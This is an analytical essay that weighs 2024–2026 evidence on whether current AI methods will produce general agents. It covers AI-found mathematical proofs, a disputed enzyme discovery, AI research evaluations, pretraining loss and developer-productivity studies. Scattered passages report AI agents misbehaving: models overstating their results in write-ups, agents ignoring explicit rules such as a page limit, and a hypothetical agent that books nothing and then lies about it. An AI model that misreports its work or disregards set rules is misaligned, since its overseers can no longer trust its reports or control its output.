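In a 2023 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge hadn't made a discovery by connecting any of it. The information scientist Don Swanson had done this by hand in 1986, when he noticed that one set of papers described how fish oil affects the blood and another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn white and numb. He proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, which neither set had mentioned. Patel's question also poses a problem for the skeptics' argument, because a system that was good at rearranging existing knowledge should have found such connections easily.

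Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (reported in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, October 2026). By 1911 Einstein had already published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows.

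Success on this test would be very hard to explain away, provided the training data contained no later text (one modern preface to an old book might be enough to invalidate the result). Failure would be much weaker evidence, because far less text survives from before 1911 than leading models train on, and nearly every physicist alive at the time failed the test too.

In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. Besiroglu (2025) writes in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* that the AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and that Litt himself decides the outcome. Litt gave 3:1 odds, so he needed to be at least 75% sure of winning for the bet to make sense.

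That July, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The obstacles he listed included long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he says he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He still wondered whether a model could come up with an interesting new definition or the right question.

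### Six months of proofs

Models first reached near-perfect scores on problems with known answers. AI earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. These results show that models can solve very hard problems, but people had already solved all of the problems in these tests.

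Open problems looked much harder until recently. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) describes tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. The system improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months.

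Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the change to May. The table lists some of the main results since then by announcement date.

| Date (2026) | Result | Found by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős unit distance conjecture | OpenAI | How often one distance can occur among points in a plane |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Whether the equations of fluid flow can break down |
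| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture and hundreds more | OpenAI | How hard it is to find nearly optimal solutions |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI | How long waves can stay sharply focused |
| 6 November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, with an Anthropic model | Whether quantum computers are much faster on random data |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | How evenly prime numbers are spread |
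| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Whether certain algebraic expressions are inherently hard to compute |
| 24 November | Matrix multiplication exponent | OpenAI | How fast anyone can multiply large grids of numbers |

Sources disagree about the size of the October release, with counts of 372, 377 and 706 results.

Some of these proofs finished work that people had begun. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that mathematicians proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and that OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which people had not proved in three dimensions until 2025.

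Other results are harder to explain as retrieval because they contradicted what experts had written for decades. A system that repeated the dominant opinion in its training data would have got the following two questions wrong. In the same announcement, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that a basic kind of logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Hundreds of papers had assumed it was true. The second question concerns multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes roughly $n^\omega$ steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that $\omega = 2$. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that $\omega = 9/4$.

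### A quantum conjecture, step by step

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good case for asking whether such proofs merely rearrange old ideas, because experts have read the proof and the statement is fairly simple. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, and reads the string $T$ times. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial $f$ in the bits, with degree $d \le 2T$ and values between 0 and 1. The *influence* of bit $i$ measures how much flipping it changes $f$:

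$$\text{Inf}_i(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\right)^2\right],$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. If $v$ is the variance of $f$, the conjecture says that some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, however long the string is.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3.$$

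Bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, while bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each and bit 3 has 0.01. Reading bit 4 alone removes about 86% of the variance. An ordinary computer can do the same with any such polynomial, reading the most influential bit, substituting its value and repeating until the polynomial hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, this doesn't take too many steps, so on most random strings a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

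PSI (Physical Superintelligence), a startup, used its research system, built around an unreleased Anthropic model, to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. People chose the problem and built the system. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know how much the startup's system contributed beyond the model.

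The proof draws on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the new proof combined several lines of research "in a rather magical way". The skeptics therefore have a point that the model rearranged existing ideas. But some specialists had built their whole research programs around this problem without finding that arrangement, so being limited to rearranging ideas seems much less restrictive than their argument requires.

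The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems less like rearrangement. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, found that it used a bizarre new code, built recursively. Her husband quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) calling it "some alien craziness". She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help.

### How much of the Riemann proof was Claude's?

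The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the *zeta function*, which ties the whole numbers to the primes:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

This formula holds when the real part of $s$ exceeds 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of $s$ is ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to $x$ can be from its expected value. This bound is about $\sqrt{x}\log x$, which has roughly half as many digits as the count itself.

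In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the problem. According to Anthropic, Claude failed but raised the proven share of zeros in the right place from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Three months later Alpöge released a proof.

The approach descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem in finite number systems. His method builds a polynomial of degree $D$ that vanishes at each of an equation's $N$ solutions, along with its first $m - 1$ derivatives. A nonzero polynomial has at most $D$ zeros, counting each one $m$ times here, so

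$$N m \le D \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

A larger $m$ gives a sharper bound. The obstacle for the original hypothesis is that whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says the proof replaces the repeated vanishing with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts.

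Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude toward the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude far outpaced him from there. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published one of the ingredients, to 16 November. The number theorist Persiflage (2026) writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge may be the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

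The proof is therefore poor evidence that AI can do such work alone, and it doesn't settle Litt's bet. OpenAI's October release is better evidence of autonomy because most of its results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Nobody needs to trust Alpöge or Claude to know whether the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof's 17 million lines of code. Dozens of people compiled it. Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, not a version with a subtly altered definition that would make the theorem trivial. Several independently written checkers then accepted every step.

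It's still unclear whether the proof contains deep new ideas. Terence Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with AI help, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. Until people understand the argument, a skeptic can say that it might be an enormous combination of known techniques, though one that nobody had managed in 167 years.

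### The medalists' objection

In September, 25 Fields medalists objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems in many fields but argues that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, because nobody could find one without it. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until students could learn it. Companies now release solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, often without properly explaining the methods or acknowledging earlier work.

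In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that human proofs can also exceed what any one person can absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages by many authors. OpenAI has moved some way toward the medalists' position. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them.

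Most of this dispute is about what mathematics is for, so someone could agree with the declaration and still expect dangerous agents next year. The dispute about ability is over whether AI can choose good questions and build theories. In *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, September 2026), Litt says that models still struggle with both. People posed every problem in the table above.

### An enzyme system that someone may have found already

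There is less evidence from the laboratory sciences. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. By early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did.

CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic said that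 it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

If the agents found the system independently, the overlap counts in their favour, because experts had thought the same thing worth pursuing. If people pointed them toward it, the agents did a large search but not the part that requires scientific judgment. Anthropic could help outsiders decide which happened by publishing the instructions and the complete logs. After agents find an unusual stretch of DNA, somebody still has to grow cells and run experiments to learn what the enzymes do, and that can take months however fast the agents work.

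For the same reason, this finding does little for Miles Brundage's chances of meeting the Nobel-caliber science condition in his bet with Marcus.

### Two papers, both rejected

AI research matters more for safety than the other sciences because agents that could do all of it might develop whatever abilities they still lack. Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, tested how well agents do this research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using *shadow evaluations*. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent, along with six days to work and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

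The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers. The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and describe five kinds of failure:

- The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data.
- They ended with less than half of their model budget spent and hours to spare, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.
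- When their own AI reviewers raised objections, they added caveats to the paper instead of trying something else.
- They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
- They ignored explicit rules, including a page limit.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that succeeded 70% of the time would fail twice in a row 9% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The logs are better evidence than the verdicts, because leaving half the budget unused while the paper has known flaws is a mistake whichever approach a reviewer prefers. Some of these failures might come from the scaffold, which could quite easily enforce a schedule or a page limit. It is less clear how a scaffold could give an agent the judgment to keep a good idea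 after one bad experiment.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

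OpenAI's figures come from its staff's ordinary work. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) breaks that average down by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff decide which tasks to hand over, and they probably hand over harder ones as agents improve, so the doubling may understate the progress.

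In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. That could limit the overall gain a great deal. If agents speed up a fraction $q$ of the work by a factor $k$ and the rest takes as long as before, the total speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-q) + q/k}.$$

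Making half of the work a hundred times faster only roughly doubles the overall pace, and speeding up 90% of it by the same amount raises the pace about ninefold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such bottlenecks to prevent explosive progress, so the fraction of the work that still needs people may matter more than how fast the agents are.

### Is checking what matters?

The simplest reading of these results is that AI succeeds where a computer can check the answer, whether or not the answer is new. This reading fits the contrast between the proofs and the rejected papers, and it has a plausible mechanism. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how models learned during 2026 to translate ordinary arguments into formal proofs, which lets them check their own work. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November they could do it in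 30 hours.

The difference between novel and known work is a poor alternative explanation, because models have proved previously unproved theorems, while models that knew of Epoch's training method still couldn't fully match it. Having a person supply the question isn't enough either, since people also did that in the shadow evaluations.

But the models failed Epoch's task even though it was checkable, so the cost of checking seems to matter too. Lean can quickly reject a faulty step and show where the fault lies, whereas testing a training method means training a model, and a bad score doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose one idea in 10,000 works and an agent has $5,000 to spend on tests. At a cent per test, it can try 500,000 ideas and will almost certainly find one that works. At $50 per test, it can try only 100, and its chance is about 1%. An agent with good judgment would need far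 fewer tries, but the rejected papers lacked good judgment.

OpenAI's own numbers also don't clearly support the idea that agents do better at work that is easier to check. Code is usually easier to check than an opinion about whether a training run looks healthy, yet agents did much worse at the code. Perhaps monitoring the runs was routine, or the code had to fit into a large system that no quick test could cover.

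How much the mathematics should worry people depends on whether the main obstacle to further progress is expensive tests or judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If the main obstacle is expensive tests, more computing power would gradually reduce it, so it would give skeptics little reassurance. If the obstacle is judgment, the strongest evidence against the skeptics would be an AI that introduced a concept as useful as the *scheme*, which reshaped algebraic geometry around 1960 and which Litt gives as an example of what models might not be able to invent. No program could score such a concept, and mathematicians would have to use it for years before they knew whether it was any good.

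## Findings cited as confirming skepticism

Between 2024 and 2026, several disappointing findings about AI convinced many people that the current paradigm was failing. Few of these findings were signposts anyone had defined in advance, so people argued about what each one meant only after seeing it.

### The pretraining slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up *pretraining*, the first stage of training, had levelled off. Gary Marcus, who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, wrote that the news confirmed his argument. The reporters relied mostly on insiders' accounts and had few measurements.

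Measurements came two years later, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the *log-perplexity* of the company's models before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which amounts to

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI used code of its own that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. Those figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

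The 2024 reports were largely right about OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. But Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 in 2026. The bigger model predicted text better, so scaling still worked, though perhaps not well enough to justify the cost.

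Skeptics were wrong to infer that AI would stop improving. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss (another name for log-perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among openly released reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier. Ivanov is not certain that this holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a complete halt in pretraining would roughly halve the pace of progress.

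Pretraining progress has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, finds that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 takes one year at the new rate, but would have taken nearly seven years at the old one.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this is mostly catching up, because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. From GPT-4 to the 0.76 model, the average fall was only about 0.04 a year, which may be a better guide to the long run than either rate. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test data. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a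 change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change would exaggerate the plateau.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic that also falls over time. This makes it hard to argue that pretraining has hit a general wall, even if 2026 turns out to have been an unusually good year.

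### Apple's puzzles

Many readers took *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves $n$ disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

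Shojaee and colleagues tested ordinary and reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond some point both kinds failed almost every time. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

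In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious error: Apple's researchers had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the full list of moves was so long. Several models wrote a correct program when asked for one that solves the puzzle with 15 disks.

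The token limit does not fully explain the models' failures. Models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 per move, far below the limit of 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so models could have written it from memory.

Two later studies support Apple's results on Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled with puzzles of about eight disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer ran out of tokens, so the token limit wasn't the main cause of failure.

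However, a model that knows the method can still collapse suddenly. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so squares the chance of getting them all right. If a model makes one uncorrected error per thousand tokens, its success rate is about 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. But unreliability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

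The River Crossing results are the clearest sign of a temporary limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with that case and also solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles with the leading models of late 2026. The best substitute is the earlier comparison with conventional planners, in which GPT-5's longest valid plan had far more steps than the 1,023 moves needed to solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. An agent with tools could write Lawsen's program and run it.

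### A disappointing GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Users found that it made simple mistakes, and they missed the friendlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon restored for paying customers. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose which model answered made GPT-5 seem worse than it was. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and many commentators asked whether progress had stalled.

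The disappointment with GPT-5 was a judgment about a product more than a measurement. People had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 scored 150, a small step up from 147 for o3 four months earlier, but GPT-5.4 Pro reached 159 only seven months later.

If there was a stall, it was short. The coding models that changed Andrej Karpathy's mind came out three months later, and the programmer Willison (2026) also describes them as an inflection point.

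A less famous result from Epoch AI gives skeptics better support. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures and found it on three, starting around when reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration reflects what companies chose to train for, as Thane Ruthenis's theory would predict.

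### Slower, but feeling faster

METR's trial of experienced programmers produced the most rigorous finding that skeptics cite. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

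Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

Becker and colleagues explicitly rejected the conclusion many people drew from their study, that AI coding tools don't work. The programmers they studied knew their large, mature projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues also said that later models might speed up the same programmers.

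METR ran a follow-up study with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that this time AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the first group and 4% for the second, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason, and one never finished a task on which AI was forbidden.

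A study can miss most of AI's benefit if programmers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one that it cuts from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

Other evidence from 2026 points to a gain of uncertain size. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents completed about 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Pull requests can be large or trivial, so this isn't the same as 24% more useful work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That pilot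 used a single task and had no group working without AI.

The 19% slowdown is therefore weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The programmers' mistaken belief that they were faster matters more now, because many of the largest claims about AI's benefits are still based on what users report.

### The 95% of pilots

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the source of the headline that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The researchers reviewed over 300 publicly described projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 business leaders. They counted a specialised tool as a success if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

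By that standard, 5% of organisations had succeeded, but only 20% had run a pilot, so about a quarter of those that ran one succeeded. The authors also warned that they relied on interviews, not official company figures. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three, so a few different answers would have changed the headline figure.

The same report gives a much higher figure, 40%, for companies that had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Employees at most companies also used personal accounts for work. In the headline number, a company counts as a failure if its expensive custom tool goes unused, even if its staff get useful help from a chatbot.

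"The GenAI Divide", a report from Project NANDA, attributes the failure of corporate AI pilots to tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. This is relevant to paradigm skepticism because it is close to Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about the lack of continual learning. But Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had an interest in that diagnosis.

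### Work that passes the test and fails review

The strongest 2026 finding on the skeptics' side concerns the quality of AI-written code. METR asked maintainers of software projects to judge code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% would produce acceptable work about 40% of the time. METR cautions that the agents might do better with feedback, which a human programmer would normally get.

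AI coding tools seem to be creating more work for reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on AI-written software, cites Faros data on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individuals were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output. Faros sells software for tracking engineering teams, and its data can't show how much of the increase AI caused. But the pattern would explain why programmers can feel much faster while their companies gain little.

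The economist Jason Furman wrote in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI in the national figures were "debatable and not large". This is weaker evidence about AI's ability than it seems. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of a little over $100 billion, about 0.3% of the US economy. If all their customers were American and gained twice what they paid, the benefit would be only about 0.7% of the economy, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

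Later models and training runs have made the pretraining slowdown, the puzzle failures and the 19% figure mostly out of date. GPT-5's reception mainly reflected what people had expected of it. Furman's judgment and the 95% figure are largely about adoption, although both may be partly due to tools that can't learn a company's habits.

The gap between passing a check and satisfying an expert has lasted longer. It also appears in the rejected papers from the shadow evaluations and in the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. But the best score on that index rose about sixfold in nine months, so skeptics would be unwise to treat the gap as permanent.

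## Which observations tell the two views apart

A disappointing result supports skepticism only if skeptics thought it more likely than their opponents did. The same rule applies to impressive results cited against skepticism. Much of the evidence in this dispute favors neither view, because both sides expected it.

### How much an observation should count

Let $A$ be the view that the current paradigm will produce general agents, $S$ be paradigm skepticism, and $E$ be an observation. Bayes' theorem gives

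$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid S)}.$$

The odds after the observation (the *posterior odds*) equal the odds before it (the *prior odds*) times the likelihood ratio. An observation is *diagnostic* if this ratio is far from one.

Suppose each side gave AI a 50% chance of winning a certain programming contest this year, and it wins. The likelihood ratio is $0.5/0.5 = 1$, so the win shouldn't change anyone's confidence in either view, however impressive it is. Someone who gave $A$ a 20% chance before the contest should still give it 20%.

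Suppose an agent does a customer-support job for six months without anyone rescuing it. People who believe $A$ had given this a 60% chance and skeptics had given it 10%, so the likelihood ratio is six. Someone who started with 20% confidence in $A$, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 6 to 4, which is 60%. Failure would have moved the same person less, to 10%, because the ratio would have been $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$.

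### Two days in search of a disagreement

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop on the dispute. Participants including Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't find any.

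Carlini then brought the authors together for the joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025. They agreed that AI might *saturate* most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, meaning that it would match or beat human experts on them. They thought a single system might do this on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also agreed that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but won't send the customer to London by accident, whereas an AI might get lost on the website, book nothing and then lie about it.

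Two of the most popular kinds of evidence, new benchmark records and screenshots of agents making mistakes such as buying the wrong ticket, therefore favour neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Kokotajlo. The essay says AI might saturate even ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on it in 2026 should not have made anyone switch sides.

Phrases such as "possible" and "not that surprised" can hide some disagreement. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would probably fix such everyday failures within 10 years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. If one side gave a 30% chance that AI would still be unreliable at booking flights in 2029 and the other gave 60%, continued failure would be weak but useful evidence, doubling the odds in favour of skepticism.

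The two views differ more over what would follow benchmark saturation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. *AI 2027* accepts that benchmark scores exaggerate usefulness, but by a smaller margin than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. A saturated benchmark becomes more informative later, once observers can see how long people continued to outperform AI at the corresponding job.

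The two camps also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side, whose median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035, agreed "only barely". People who both say "probably not" can still disagree a great deal. If one person gives strong AGI by 2029 a 30% chance and another gives it 1%, its arrival would multiply the odds favoring the first person's view by 30. Its absence would multiply those odds by only about 0.7, so each year without strong AGI would strengthen the skeptics' case only a little.

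### When both sides are surprised

The joint essay contains another shared expectation, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. On a loose reading, this expectation failed in October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved hundreds of open mathematical results, most from a single prompt.

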